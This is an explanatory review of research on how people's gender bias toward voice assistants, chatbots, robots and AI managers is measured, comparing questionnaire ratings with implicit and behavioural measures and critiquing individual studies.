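# Implicit and explicit measures of gender bias toward conversational agents: questionnaires and behavioural data

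## Gendered agents and the meaning of explicit and implicit bias

Gender bias toward a conversational agent is a difference in how people judge or treat otherwise identical agents because of the gender they perceive in them. An agent here is anything people interact with as if it had goals of its own, such as a voice assistant, chatbot, virtual character or robot. Researchers have studied this bias since the 1990s using explicit and implicit measures. With an explicit measure, or self-report, they ask people directly for their judgement, usually on a rating scale. With an implicit measure, they instead infer bias from people's response speed, choices or conduct. Many implicit measures are also behavioural, which means they record what people do with the agent, such as whether they follow its advice.

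Explicit and implicit measures of bias can give different results. In an invented example, a bank adds a savings assistant to its app, giving half its customers a male-sounding voice and half a female-sounding one, with the same script. In a survey afterwards, customers rate both versions equally competent and likeable. But account records show that 600 of 1,000 customers who heard the male-sounding voice moved money as it advised, compared with 480 of 1,000 who heard the female-sounding one. A researcher would find no gender bias from the survey alone, but a good deal of it from the records alone. With both, the researcher would have to work out what the survey missed and whether the voices differed in something besides gender, such as clarity.

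### How gender cues work

A gender cue is a feature that leads people to see an agent as male, female or neither. Pitch is an easy one to manipulate. Clifford Nass, whose research group at Stanford began this line of work, and his colleagues ran an experiment with two obviously synthetic voices, one at 220 hertz and one at 115. The computer argued for one option in each of a series of dilemmas, and people accepted its suggestions significantly more often when it had the lower voice. In an earlier study, Byron Reeves and Nass showed viewers six women and altered only their voices by boosting or cutting the low frequencies. Viewers rated the women with masculine-sounding voices higher on drive, willpower and reasoning skill. Visible cues include hair length, body shape and clothing. A man's hat or pink earmuffs are enough to change how people classify a robot.

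The situation in which an agent is used can affect what gender people expect it to have, even when the agent itself gives no gender cues. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023), in *How Can I Help You?*, described nine online banking and shopping situations to 102 French-speaking participants and asked what gender would suit a chatbot in each, from 1 for male to 5 for female. The chatbot had no name, voice or face. The average answer was 2.67 for stereotypically male situations and 3.42 for stereotypically female ones. Both averages are fairly close to the midpoint, so the situation shifted expectations only modestly. Participants also only imagined the chatbot and never used it.

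The designer's choice of cue also doesn't determine what gender people perceive. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, cite research in which people regarded some female-voiced assistants as neutral, or as something different from either gender. In other research, reviewed in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, listeners assigned a binary gender to ambiguous voices. Careful experimenters therefore include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants perceived the intended gender. Without one, a finding of "no bias" may only mean that participants didn't perceive the gender as intended.

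### Computers as social actors

A voice's pitch setting can matter even to someone who knows that the voice comes from a machine. The usual explanation is the "computers are social actors" (CASA) account, which Nass and colleagues put forward in 1994. They proposed that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, even though they know that a computer has no feelings or intentions. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this behaviour mindless and gave gender stereotyping as a leading example. To test this, they took an established finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again.

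*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes Reeves and Nass's evolutionary explanation for why people react socially to computers. They argued that for nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other humans, produced rich social behaviour, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social signals. Computers have existed for only a few decades, which is too short a time for people to evolve a separate reaction to them. Reeves and Nass considered the social reaction unconscious, in that people automatically accept what seems real as real. They distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious and rather effortful belief that a thing has human characteristics.

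Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green brought gender into the programme in 1997, and research on gendered agents largely builds on their experiment. A computer with a recorded male or female voice tutored participants on a stereotypically male topic, computers and technology, and a stereotypically female one, love and relationships. After participants took a test on the material, an evaluator computer with a different recorded male or female voice praised the tutor's performance. Participants then rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships than the male-voiced tutor, and less informative about technology. They also found praise more convincing when it came from a male voice. Nass and Yen add in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (2010) that men and women stereotyped the computers alike, and that all denied afterwards that the voice had made any difference.

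These gender findings are all ratings, so an experiment that people cite for automatic, unthinking bias rests on explicit measures. The bias looked implicit because participants judged a tutor without being asked to compare men with women, and the stereotype showed up only when the researchers compared averages across voices. The ratings don't show whether the same participants would have acted on the female-voiced tutor's technical advice less often.

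Later evidence for this account is mixed. Heyselaar repeated Nass's 1994 politeness experiment, in which people evaluated a text-only tutoring computer either on that same computer or on an identical one next door. The original participants, ten to a condition, rated the computer higher when they answered on it, at 5.6 against 4.5 on a ten-point index. Heyselaar's 132 participants gave 5.7 in both conditions. She suggests that the effect depends on novelty and fades as a technology becomes ordinary, but adds that people today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite to both. Her experiment tested politeness without a voice or gender cue, so it bears on the general theory more than on gender stereotyping.

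Jones and Zellou ran a closer test of the 1997 result in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024). They rebuilt the tutor as an app with Amazon's text-to-speech voices and new facts on the same two topics, and had 85 American undergraduates use it online. The voice's gender had no significant effect on what the students remembered or on how competent, knowledgeable, likeable or helpful they found the tutor. The scales could detect a social bias, because students rated the Spanish-accented voices lower on competence, knowledge and helpfulness.

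That null result is weaker evidence about the 1997 stereotype, which concerned the fit between voice and topic. Each student in the newer study heard one gender on one topic and the other gender on the other, so the fit varied only between groups of students, which makes the comparison less precise. For competence, the estimate was in the direction expected from the 1997 result (0.15, with a standard error of 0.09 and p = 0.11). These data are stronger evidence against a large stereotype effect than against a modest one.

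Researchers still start from CASA in 2026. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats its core assumption as valid, with possible limits for desktop machines. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) raises a different limit, that the classic experiments typically put people through a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots adapt to their users and carry information from one conversation to the next. A gender stereotype might fade over months of use or become entrenched. The 1990s experiments cannot show which, so it seems safest to treat CASA as a hypothesis to test for each kind of agent and each cue.

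### Three meanings of "implicit"

Nass and his colleagues used "automatic", "unconscious" and "mindless" almost interchangeably, and many later authors have done the same with "implicit". The word can mean that a person is unaware of the bias, that the response is automatic (fast, unintended or hard to stop), or only that the bias was measured without asking the person about it.

These can easily occur separately. A customer of the invented bank might believe that men understand money better, follow the male voice for that reason, and readily say so. The account records capture this bias without anyone having to ask the customer about it, so they are an implicit measure, but the customer is fully aware of the bias and acts on it deliberately. Another customer might notice feeling slightly more confident on hearing the male voice and be unable to suppress the feeling, in which case the response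 is automatic but the customer knows about it. A log of who followed the advice can't establish unawareness or automaticity. Researchers would have to find out what people know about their own responses to show unawareness, and make deliberate control difficult to show automaticity, for example by hurrying people or measuring reactions in fractions of a second.

The confusion is partly historical, and Gawronski (2019) traces it to two research traditions. The evaluative priming task, in which a word or picture speeds up or slows down the judgement that follows it, grew out of research on attitudes that come to mind automatically. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that infers mental associations from response times, grew out of research on implicit memory, where past experience shapes what people do even though they cannot recall it. The field's two best-known instruments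 were therefore based on different senses of "implicit". Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022) argues for keeping only automaticity, because automatically activated associations, stereotypes and attitudes are what researchers in this tradition have studied for thirty years. That definition suits timed laboratory tasks but fits the bank's records poorly, since the customers could take as long as they liked to decide.

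Studies of agents should start from the modest sense of "implicit", in which a measure is implicit if it does not rely on asking participants about their bias. Claims that participants are unaware of the bias, or that it operates automatically, each need their own evidence.

### Something people do or something people have

The wording reflects a disagreement about what kind of thing implicit bias is. The more common view is that it is a hidden mental state. Yumusak's *Implicit Bias and the Unconscious* describes implicit biases as "largely automatic and unconscious evaluations that people possess". On this view, a test like the IAT works somewhat like a thermometer, in that the score indicates the strength of a state inside the person, which drives behaviour elsewhere.

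In *Implicit Bias is Behavior* (2019), the psychologist Jan De Houwer proposes that implicit bias is something people do. He defines it as behaviour that is implicitly influenced by cues to another person's social group. By "implicit" he means automatic, which can mean quick, effortless, unintentional, unconscious or hard to control, and these features need not occur together. On this view, an IAT score is an instance of biased behaviour under tight experimental control. De Houwer compares it to driving in a simulator. How well simulator driving predicts driving on the road depends on how similar the two situations are, and there is no need to assume that the simulator measures an inner driving essence.

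His main scientific objection to the hidden-state view is that when a test score fails to predict how people behave, it is very hard to tell whether the test measured the state badly or the theory of how the state affects behaviour is wrong. He also thinks people resist less when told that a cue affected their behaviour than when told that there is a hidden force inside them, though he grants that this needs testing. His definition leaves open whether a given bias is morally wrong.

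The behavioural view has drawbacks. De Houwer concedes that demonstrating an automatic influence is difficult even in the laboratory. If different biased acts share no underlying state, researchers also need another reason to expect that a person who shows bias in one task will show it in the next. De Houwer calls this link between tasks a plausible assumption. He allows theories about mental causes but wants researchers to describe the behaviour separately from its explanation. His definition also refers to the social group that others belong to, and a savings assistant belongs to no gender. The definition therefore applies to machines only if people respond to a gender cue in a machine roughly as they would in a person, which is CASA's claim.

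The interpretation of the bank's results depends on how bias is defined. If bias is a hidden state, the survey and the account records are conflicting measurements of it, and one of them must be wrong. If bias is behaviour, rating an assistant and moving money are two acts performed under different conditions, and the task is to find out under which conditions the assistant's voice affects what people do. The second view assumes less and still allows a search for a common cause later.

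### Trust, compliance and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Compliance is doing what the agent asks or recommends. Reliance is using the agent's advice or output in a decision, whether or not it is correct. Compliance and reliance often occur together, but a customer who planned to save £100 and settles on £200 after the agent recommends £300 has relied on the advice without fully complying. A customer who types in a phone number because the agent requests it has complied but had no advice to rely on.

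Trust in a system can differ from reliance on it. Lost drivers follow navigation systems they distrust, and locals ignore good ones because they know the road. A questionnaire item such as "I would follow this assistant's advice" measures the intention to rely on the assistant, which is self-report even though the item sounds behavioural.

Published definitions of trust vary. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, which reports experiments with non-humanoid robots, defines trust as the trustee's ability to perform an action that the other party expects and could rely on. This makes trust a property of the robot, so a gap in trust between a male and a female robot would be a difference between the machines, whereas under the attitude definition it would be a difference in how people regard them.

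Researchers who study alarms define compliance and reliance more narrowly. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. A nurse who runs to every alarm but keeps checking the quiet monitors complies without relying. Their figures for "reliance" are therefore not comparable with figures for how much people use a chatbot's advice.

### The agent's gender and the participant's gender

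In this field, "gender effect" can refer to the effect of the agent's gender or to a difference between male and female participants. If customers follow the male-sounding assistant more often than the female-sounding one, the agent's gender has affected their behaviour, which is bias toward the agent. If women follow both assistants more often than men do, the participant's gender is associated with a difference between users, but neither assistant has been treated less favourably than the other.

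The two can also combine. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of women and men. Women follow the female voice 60% of the time and the male voice 50%, while men do the reverse. Each voice averages 55%, so an analysis of voice alone would find no difference, even though both groups treat the voices differently. The experiment with the 220- and 115-hertz voices found something similar. People accepted the male voice's suggestions more often overall, but favoured the voice of their own gender on trustworthiness and attractiveness.

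To detect such patterns, a study has to vary or record each gender separately. Lee, Liao and Ryu, in *Children's responses to computer-synthesized speech in educational media* (2007), crossed the child's gender, the voice's gender and the gender associated with the lesson's content among 80 fifth-graders. This design lets researchers distinguish the effect of matching the voice to the lesson from the effect of matching it to the child, but each of the eight combinations had only about ten children. Jones and Zellou, whose sample had 61 women and 24 men, left participant gender out of their statistical models, so their averages could conceal opposite responses from the two groups.

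The evidence for the two effects also differs in strength. Experimenters can assign an agent's voice at random, so they can attribute a difference between voices to the voice itself. Because they cannot assign participants' gender, a difference between men and women may reflect age, experience with technology or attitudes that happen to vary with gender. Pinelli and colleagues measured one such attitude, hostile sexism, which is antagonism toward women. In their first study, participants' own gender did not usefully improve the model of which gender suited the chatbot, but hostile sexism changed how strongly the situation influenced the answer.

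## Questionnaires used to measure gender bias toward agents

In a typical questionnaire study of gender bias, people meet agents that differ only in their gender cues and rate each agent's character, trustworthiness or suitability for a job. Some questionnaires also measure respondents' attitudes toward women and men to find out whether those attitudes affect how they rate the agents.

### Rating scales for the agent

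Many scales come from research on how people form impressions of one another. The two main dimensions in that research are warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence (ability and skill). Women are stereotyped as warmer and men as more competent, so researchers look for the same pattern in ratings of agents. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated a chatbot's competence by agreeing or disagreeing that it was "intelligent", "capable" and "effective". *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured warmth by asking whether the chatbot's answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic. Neither study was about gender, but researchers could use the same items to compare a male chatbot with a female one.

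Other scales list traits stereotypically associated with men or women. The masculine traits usually concern agency, meaning assertiveness and independence, and the feminine ones concern communion, meaning care for others. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, showed participants avatar faces for a virtual assistant and asked how far each avatar could "behave as a leader" or "make important decisions" (agency), and "show affection" or "feel empathy" (communion). Agency overlaps with competence, but an assistant can be assertive without being competent. Pinelli and colleagues chose to measure competence and warmth in their chatbot study because they thought agency, which concerns acting in the world, had little relevance to a conversational agent.

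Two studies can produce different results about trust simply because their questionnaires measure different things. "I can trust the chatbot", from the 2025 study, refers to the chatbot that participants have just used. *The Decision to Verify* used statements about chatbots in general, such as "AI chatbots are reliable", so the answers might barely depend on whether the chatbot in the experiment seemed male or female. Pinelli and colleagues counted "trustworthy" as a warmth trait.

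On task-suitability scales, participants rate how well an agent would do a particular job, such as guarding a house or looking after children. These scales measure the stereotype most directly, since participants judge the match between an agent and a role.

Researchers usually average several items into one score and report Cronbach's alpha, which is normally between 0 and 1 and is higher when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. Reina and colleagues' agency and communion scales both had alphas of 0.93, while Pinelli and colleagues' warmth and competence scales ranged from 0.69 to 0.74. A high alpha does not establish what a scale measures. The Siena researchers' "interaction" scale had an alpha of 0.94, but it combined trusting the avatar, wanting to interact with it and wanting its help with work or study, and a gender cue could affect each of these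 differently.

### Sexism inventories

The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, by the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske, measures sexism in the respondent rather than any quality of the agent. Its short version has six items on hostile sexism, such as "women seek power by having control over men", and six on benevolent sexism, such as "many women have a kind of purity that men do not". Benevolent sexism sounds flattering but treats women as fragile and in need of protection. A companion questionnaire, the Ambivalence toward Men Inventory, measures hostility and benevolence toward men. Benevolence toward men includes the beliefs that men are competent and that women have a duty to care for them.

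A high sexism score does not by itself show bias toward an agent, because someone might hold hostile views about women and still rate a female-voiced assistant the same as a male-voiced one. To connect the two, researchers test whether the difference between the agents' ratings changes with the respondent's sexism score. If people with high scores rate all agents equally higher, sexism helps predict the ratings, but this effect is not gender bias.

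The inventory's position in the questionnaire can also matter. Pinelli and colleagues gave it first and presented it as a separate study, so participants would not connect it with the chatbot questions. Reina and colleagues gave it last, after participants had rated nine faces and could have guessed that the study was about gender.

### Calculating bias from ratings

The simplest measure of bias is the difference between the average ratings of two matched agents. Because stereotypes often concern who suits which job, researchers also look for an interaction, which here means that the effect of the agent's gender depends on the task. Suppose the bank from the earlier example also offers advice on buying gifts, and customers rate the assistant's competence from 1 to 7:

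| | Savings advice | Gift advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-sounding voice | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Female-sounding voice | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Male minus female | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The average difference between the voices is zero, but the interaction is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8 points. The same calculation works with the participant's gender, or with high and low sexism scores, in place of the task.

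Whether a difference in ratings is large depends on how much ratings vary from person to person. Researchers therefore often report partial eta-squared, the proportion of variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis. An effect of 0.01, or about 1% of the remaining variation, can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough.

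### Findings on traits and tasks

In a well-known study published in 2012, Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel at Bielefeld University found gender stereotyping of robots. Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot* describes how 60 students, half of them women, evaluated pictures of two robot heads that were identical except that one had longer hair and slightly curved lips, and the other had shorter hair and straight lips. The students rated the robots on 12 agentic traits, such as "assertive", and 12 communal ones, such as "affectionate", and said how likely they would be to use each robot for various jobs. They considered the short-haired robot better suited to repairing devices and guarding a house, and the long-haired one better suited to housework and care. According to the abstract, reproduced in Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012), participants also saw the short-haired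 robot as more agentic and the long-haired robot as more communal.

The students never used either robot and had little besides the heads to judge by. That makes the experiment good at detecting a stereotype, but watching a robot repair a dishwasher would have been better evidence than its hair of what it could do.

Body shape can have a similar effect. Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse (2019), in *The (fe)male robot*, varied the waist-to-hip ratio and shoulder width of a robot's torso, and participants associated the female shape more with communal traits and stereotypically female tasks. Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, found that people rated robots with masculine bodies as more suitable for masculine tasks, but body shape did not affect their ratings for feminine tasks.

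In *Female by Default?*, Tolmeijer, Zierau and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment with 234 participants and two tasks. They used male and female voices, each at a low and a high pitch, plus a gender-ambiguous voice. Using both pitches for each gender helps separate the effects of pitch and gender, which the Stanford experiment could not do with one high and one low voice. Participants' trait ratings followed gender stereotypes. The researchers call this "implicit stereotyping", although trait ratings are an explicit measure. Trust in the ambiguous voice did not differ significantly from trust in the gendered voices, but this does not establish that people trust them equally, because the study was exploratory and limited in size.

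Other experiments have found no effect of the agent's gender. In *People’s Perceptions of Gendered Robots* (2021), 89 participants rated robots that varied in gender and task. Their ratings of the robot's competence and their trust in its ability to do the job depended on the task, not on the robot's gender.

Perugia and Lisy's (2022) review, *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, helps explain these mixed results. It covers 35 papers on humanoid robots, published between 2005 and 2021, with 3,902 participants in total. The review concluded that a robot's gender does not affect how much people like or accept it, and that its strongest effect is on stereotyping. A questionnaire that measures only how much people like an agent may therefore miss bias that a question about which jobs suit it would reveal. The review included only studies that varied gender on a single robot model, which makes the comparisons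 within each study cleaner. Its conclusions may not carry over to chatbots or voice assistants, which have no body.

Bias can also appear in only some participants. Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?*, showed 282 people a video of an AI finance coach with a synthetic male or female voice. The coach either acted independently (high agency) or left more control to the user (low agency). Men reported that the low-agency female coach satisfied their need for autonomy significantly better than the high-agency one, and this greater satisfaction was associated with a stronger intention to use the coach. Women showed no such difference. The men's response fits a stereotype about how a female assistant should behave, which the study could not have tested by comparing only male and female voices.

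### Sexism scores and avatar ratings

In Pinelli and colleagues' first study of what gender would suit a chatbot in different situations, each participant saw all nine situations and could have worked out the hypothesis by comparing them. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 271 French-speaking participants, who each saw one situation and learned whether the customer was a man or a woman. On the same five-point scale from male to female, the average answer was 2.84 for stereotypically male situations and 3.23 for stereotypically female ones. This gap was about half that in the first study, but still statistically significant. The customer's gender made no difference.

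As in the first study, the situation had more influence on people who scored higher on hostile sexism. Benevolent sexism had no such effect in either study. Participants also wanted slightly more competence from the chatbot in male situations than in female ones (4.62 against 4.46 out of 5 in both studies). Warmth showed no consistent pattern. In the second study, the neutral situations had the lowest competence rating, 4.36, which a simple stereotype of male competence does not explain.

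Because the chatbot was imaginary, these answers measure expectations about an agent, not reactions to one. The researchers told participants to answer from the customer's point of view, hoping to make them less worried about seeming prejudiced. This may well have helped, but it could also have led some participants to report what they thought other people wanted.

Reina and colleagues, at the University of Siena, had 359 participants each rate nine computer-generated faces: three masculine, three feminine and three neutral. They recruited almost equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people. The avatar's gender had no significant effect on ratings of agency, communion, likeability, attractiveness or willingness to interact. Non-binary participants gave lower ratings than men and women on every scale, whatever the avatar's gender. Their mean agency rating was 3.26 out of 7, compared with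 4.41 for women and 4.52 for men.

Sexism scores accounted for much of that gap. Non-binary participants scored lower on all the prejudice measures, and once the researchers adjusted for these, the groups no longer differed significantly on agency, communion or likeability. But this is mostly not evidence of bias toward male or female avatars, since people who scored higher on hostility toward men, for example, gave higher ratings to avatars of every gender. Reina and colleagues suggest that some participants may have tended to choose high numbers on both the sexism items and the avatar ratings.

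In a few exceptions, prejudice did change the effect of avatar gender. Women with higher hostile sexism scores rated feminine avatars higher on both agency and communion, but did not rate the other avatars higher. One would expect hostility toward women to lower these ratings, at least for communion. The researchers describe the effect as small and only marginally significant (p = 0.048), and because they tested so many combinations of scales and groups, it needs replication before anyone builds a theory on it.

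Reina and colleagues suggest that weak gender cues may explain why these faces produced no stereotyping when Eyssel and Hegel's robots did. They had cropped the faces at the forehead, so the avatars had no hair, and there was no body, clothing or voice either. Thirty people in an earlier study could tell the masculine, feminine and neutral faces apart when asked to, but noticing an avatar's gender may not be enough to make people apply a stereotype to it. The analysis also had less power to detect an effect of avatar gender than a sample of 359 people suggests, because it allowed for differences between individual faces and there were only three faces per gender.

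### Ratings of AI managers

Stereotypes may matter more when an agent has authority over people. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put 556 US adults into online teams of three and had them pick out a robber from five cartoon suspects. They told each team that a manager would give the best player a £0.50 award, and introduced the manager, with a picture, as human or AI and as male, female or of unspecified gender. There was actually no manager, and the winner was chosen at random. Participants rated the manager from 0 to 10 on trustworthiness, competence, fairness and their own willingness to work with a similar manager, before the game and again after the award.

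Before the game, participants rated male and female managers in general at around 7 on average, and gender made little difference. After the award, winners rated their managers more favourably, especially male ones, and everyone else rated them less favourably. Ratings of female AI managers fell the most. Among men, the effect was statistically significant on all four ratings. If this result holds up, a questionnaire given before people have any stake in the agent's decisions could miss a bias that appears once a decision goes against them.

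But the evidence for it is rather weak. The study had 556 participants and six kinds of manager, which leaves about 15 winners and 31 non-winners of each gender per kind of manager. The main regression also compares every group with people who received an award from a male human manager. The estimate for non-winners with a female AI manager therefore combines the effects of losing, of having an AI manager and of the manager's gender. Comparing non-winners under female and male AI managers would isolate the effect of the manager's gender.

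*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) followed this up with two larger, preregistered experiments. In one, 1,157 people read a short description that called an AI manager "she", "he" or "the manager" and suggested high or low competence. The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings, even among people who did not receive the award. In that group, wording that suggested high competence improved all six ratings.

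In the other experiment, 1,348 people saw the AI manager's face and read no description. To make the faces, the researchers had repeatedly asked a separate group which of two blurry images looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman, and then averaged the choices. This time gender made a difference. Participants rated feminine-looking managers as more trustworthy and more competent than masculine-looking ones, which was the opposite of the 2025 study's result. The advantage was small and appeared mainly among award winners. Perceived gender accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either rating, while winning or losing accounted for 6 to 7%.

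Participants often disagreed with the researchers about a face's gender, so Han and colleagues grouped the faces by how each participant saw them. This grouping reflects the gender that participants perceived, but it loses part of the benefit of random assignment. Participants rated the face's femininity and masculinity at the end of the experiment, after the manager's decision, so trusting the manager might have led some of them to see its face as more feminine.

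The 2026 experiments have more than four times as many participants as the original, so they deserve more weight. Neither found the general penalty for female AI managers that the 2025 study reported, so that penalty is doubtful. They suggest that a face can produce gender differences in ratings where a pronoun does not. But in all three experiments, the "AI" was only a label, description or picture attached to a random decision, and participants never talked to it. People might react differently to a manager built on a large language model that discussed their work and explained its choice.

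### Information that only self-report can supply

Researchers usually have to ask people what gender they perceive in an agent, because it may differ from the gender the designers intended. Han and colleagues' "male" face looked relatively feminine to some participants, and their "neutral" face looked male to some and female to others. The bank's records could show that a customer ignored the female-sounding assistant, but not whether the customer thought it sounded female.

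Asking people is also the most direct way to learn what they believe. Two customers might both ignore the assistant's savings advice, one because he thinks women know less about money and the other because she finds the voice hard to understand. Their account records would look the same, but a sexism inventory and questions about the assistant's competence and the clarity of its voice could help to distinguish their reasons.

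Self-report can also capture how people experienced an interaction, which may suggest why they responded as they did. Cui and Yasseri asked participants to rate their own and their teammates' contributions to the team. Those who thought they had contributed more than the others but received no award gave their managers lower ratings, which suggests that a sense of unfairness, as well as any gender bias, affected the ratings. Open-ended questions can reveal explanations that the researchers had not thought of. Pinelli and colleagues used them to check whether participants had guessed the study's purpose.

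The reason someone gives for a choice is good evidence of how they understand it, but weaker evidence of what caused it, as the denials in the 1997 tutoring experiment illustrate.

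## How questionnaire ratings can miss bias

People can give a male-sounding and a female-sounding agent the same ratings and still treat them differently. Many studies could not detect this difference in treatment. Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, note that most earlier work on stereotypes about voice assistants relied mainly on people's subjective evaluations. Ratings can miss a difference in treatment for several reasons, each of which researchers can test.

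### Social desirability

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A customer of the invented bank who trusts men more with money may realise that this sounds sexist and give both voices a 5. Some people do this deliberately, while others want to think of themselves as fair and may believe the answer they give.

The risk seems greatest when one person rates both a male and a female agent, because the study's purpose is then easy to guess and equal ratings are easy to give. But people who guess the purpose don't always hide the stereotype. In Pinelli and colleagues' chatbot studies, the gap between stereotypically male and female situations was about twice as large when participants saw all nine situations as when each saw only one. Hiding a stereotype should have made the gap smaller. Participants who saw all nine may have noticed the pattern and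 given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or seeing the situations side by side may have made the differences clearer.

Most of the evidence on how much bias people hide comes from research on racial attitudes. In US surveys, the share of white Americans who agreed that Black people should have an equal chance at any job rose from 45% in 1942 to 97% in 1972. Attitudes probably changed, and people probably also became less willing to admit to prejudice. *Social Desirability in Stereotype Measures*, which cites these figures, compares what people tell an interviewer about racial stereotypes with what they answer privately on a computer, and concludes that social desirability does not seriously distort what they tell interviewers. Someone who rates a chatbot anonymously online faces even less social pressure, so social desirability alone probably doesn't hide a large gender bias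 in such studies.

Researchers could test directly whether participants hide bias by varying how private their answers are. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which more than 150 straight students took an IAT about gay and straight couples. Those who expected the researchers to see their results showed significantly less bias than those who expected privacy. People can therefore adjust their responses even on a timed test, and adjusting a rating is much easier. In a study of agents, researchers could promise anonymity to half the participants and tell the rest that an experimenter will go through their answers with them. If the gap between ratings of male and female agents is larger among the anonymous participants, the others were probably hiding some of their bias.

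In a list experiment, nobody has to admit to any particular opinion. Half the participants read four harmless statements, and the other half read the same four plus "I would rather take financial advice from a male voice." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of people agree with the extra statement. The estimate is imprecise because people's answers to the harmless statements also vary. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that common remedies for social desirability can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. An odd-looking list about male and female voices could well do both.

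In an older technique, the bogus pipeline, researchers convince participants that a machine can detect their true attitudes, so hiding them seems to have little point. *Social-desirability bias* describes a 1993 meta-analysis of twenty years of this research, which concluded that the technique worked but had gone out of fashion, perhaps because it was cumbersome. The technique also requires researchers to deceive participants.

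### Stated preferences for female voices

Wanting to make a good impression can also lead people to report a preference they don't otherwise show. Mitchell, Ho, Patel and MacDorman (2011) compared explicit and implicit evaluations of synthesized speech. According to the Indiana University School of Informatics and Computing's *Alexa, Siri, Cortana*, both women and men said they preferred the female voices, which they described as "warmer". The implicit measure showed the same preference in women but no preference in men.

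The researchers attribute such gaps to impression management, in which people adjust their answers to control how others see them. Men may have praised the female voices because doing so seemed pleasant or expected. If so, the questionnaire overstated men's preference for female voices rather than missing a bias. MacDorman argues that implicit measures can detect this kind of distortion and help designers predict what users will do.

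The results also fit other explanations. When asked for an opinion, men may have thought about warmth, which the quick implicit test might not capture. That test could also have been too imprecise to detect a small preference among men. Comparing private with public answers would test impression management better than comparing two measures that differ in many ways. The study also concerned which voices people preferred, and a bank customer could find the female voice warmer but still follow the male voice's advice about money.

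### Limited self-knowledge

People can also answer honestly and be wrong about their own bias. A customer may sincerely deny being biased because they think they followed the male-sounding assistant for the quality of its advice, and haven't noticed that the same advice seemed less convincing in a female voice.

The main evidence from research on computers is that people respond to them socially and then deny it. Nass and Moon reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers or reciprocated help from them, and argued that intentional social behaviour could not explain the results. Nass later wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that people "adamantly deny a social response". He added that they had as much time as they wanted to answer, so they weren't responding in a hurry.

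These denials are weaker evidence than they seem. In most of the experiments, researchers found the effect by comparing the averages of separate groups. A participant who heard only the female-voiced tutor and gave it a 5 could hardly know, even by introspection, whether she would have given the male-voiced tutor a 6. Another problem, which Nass pointed out, is that asking people whether they try to be polite to computers suggests that they should think of the computer as a person. People may say no because they reject that idea, or because saying yes would be embarrassing.

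A better test is to ask people to predict their own responses. Adam Hahn and colleagues did this in 2014 with five IATs comparing social groups, such as Black and white people, or children and adults. Participants read an explanation of spontaneous reactions, looked at the pictures they would see in each test and predicted their five results. The researchers then checked whether each person's higher predictions went with their higher scores. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, give the median correlation as 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, a meta-analysis of 17 replications by Hahn or under his close supervision, found that participants in all 17 could predict their pattern of scores. After correction, the average correlation was 0.61 in the laboratory and 0.37 online.

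The same method works for gender stereotypes. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) asked 86 people, nearly all students, to predict their scores on five IATs, including one about gender and family or career and another about gender and language or mathematics. The average correlation between predictions and scores was 0.63. Participants had also rated how strongly they associated each trait with women or men, and these explicit ratings correlated with their scores at 0.52. When the researchers analysed both together, the ratings explained almost nothing about the scores that the predictions did not. Participants could therefore report something about their spontaneous associations that they had left out of their ratings.

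These results suggest that such bias isn't simply hidden from people. But participants may also have been reporting common knowledge about stereotypes. Rahmani Azad and colleagues matched each participant's scores with the predictions of another participant chosen at random, repeated this 1,000 times and still found an average correlation of 0.56. People's own predictions were more accurate every time, so they had some personal insight, but shared knowledge accounted for much of the accuracy. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* raises a similar objection, that the earlier tests all used familiar groups that participants already knew a lot about. People might find it harder to predict their bias toward an unfamiliar synthetic voice, although the stereotypes it brings to mind are familiar.

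Participants were much worse at judging how the strength of their associations compared with other people's. In the gender study, the correlation between predictions and scores across people was only 0.24. Goedderz and Hahn found a likely reason by comparing the social-group tests with IATs about baked goods. For similar scores, people who took the food tests tended to predict a "moderate" or "strong" preference, while a separate group who took the social-group tests tended to predict only a "mild" one. A customer who strongly favours the male-sounding assistant and another who barely favours it might both tick "slightly prefer", and the survey would show a mild bias in both.

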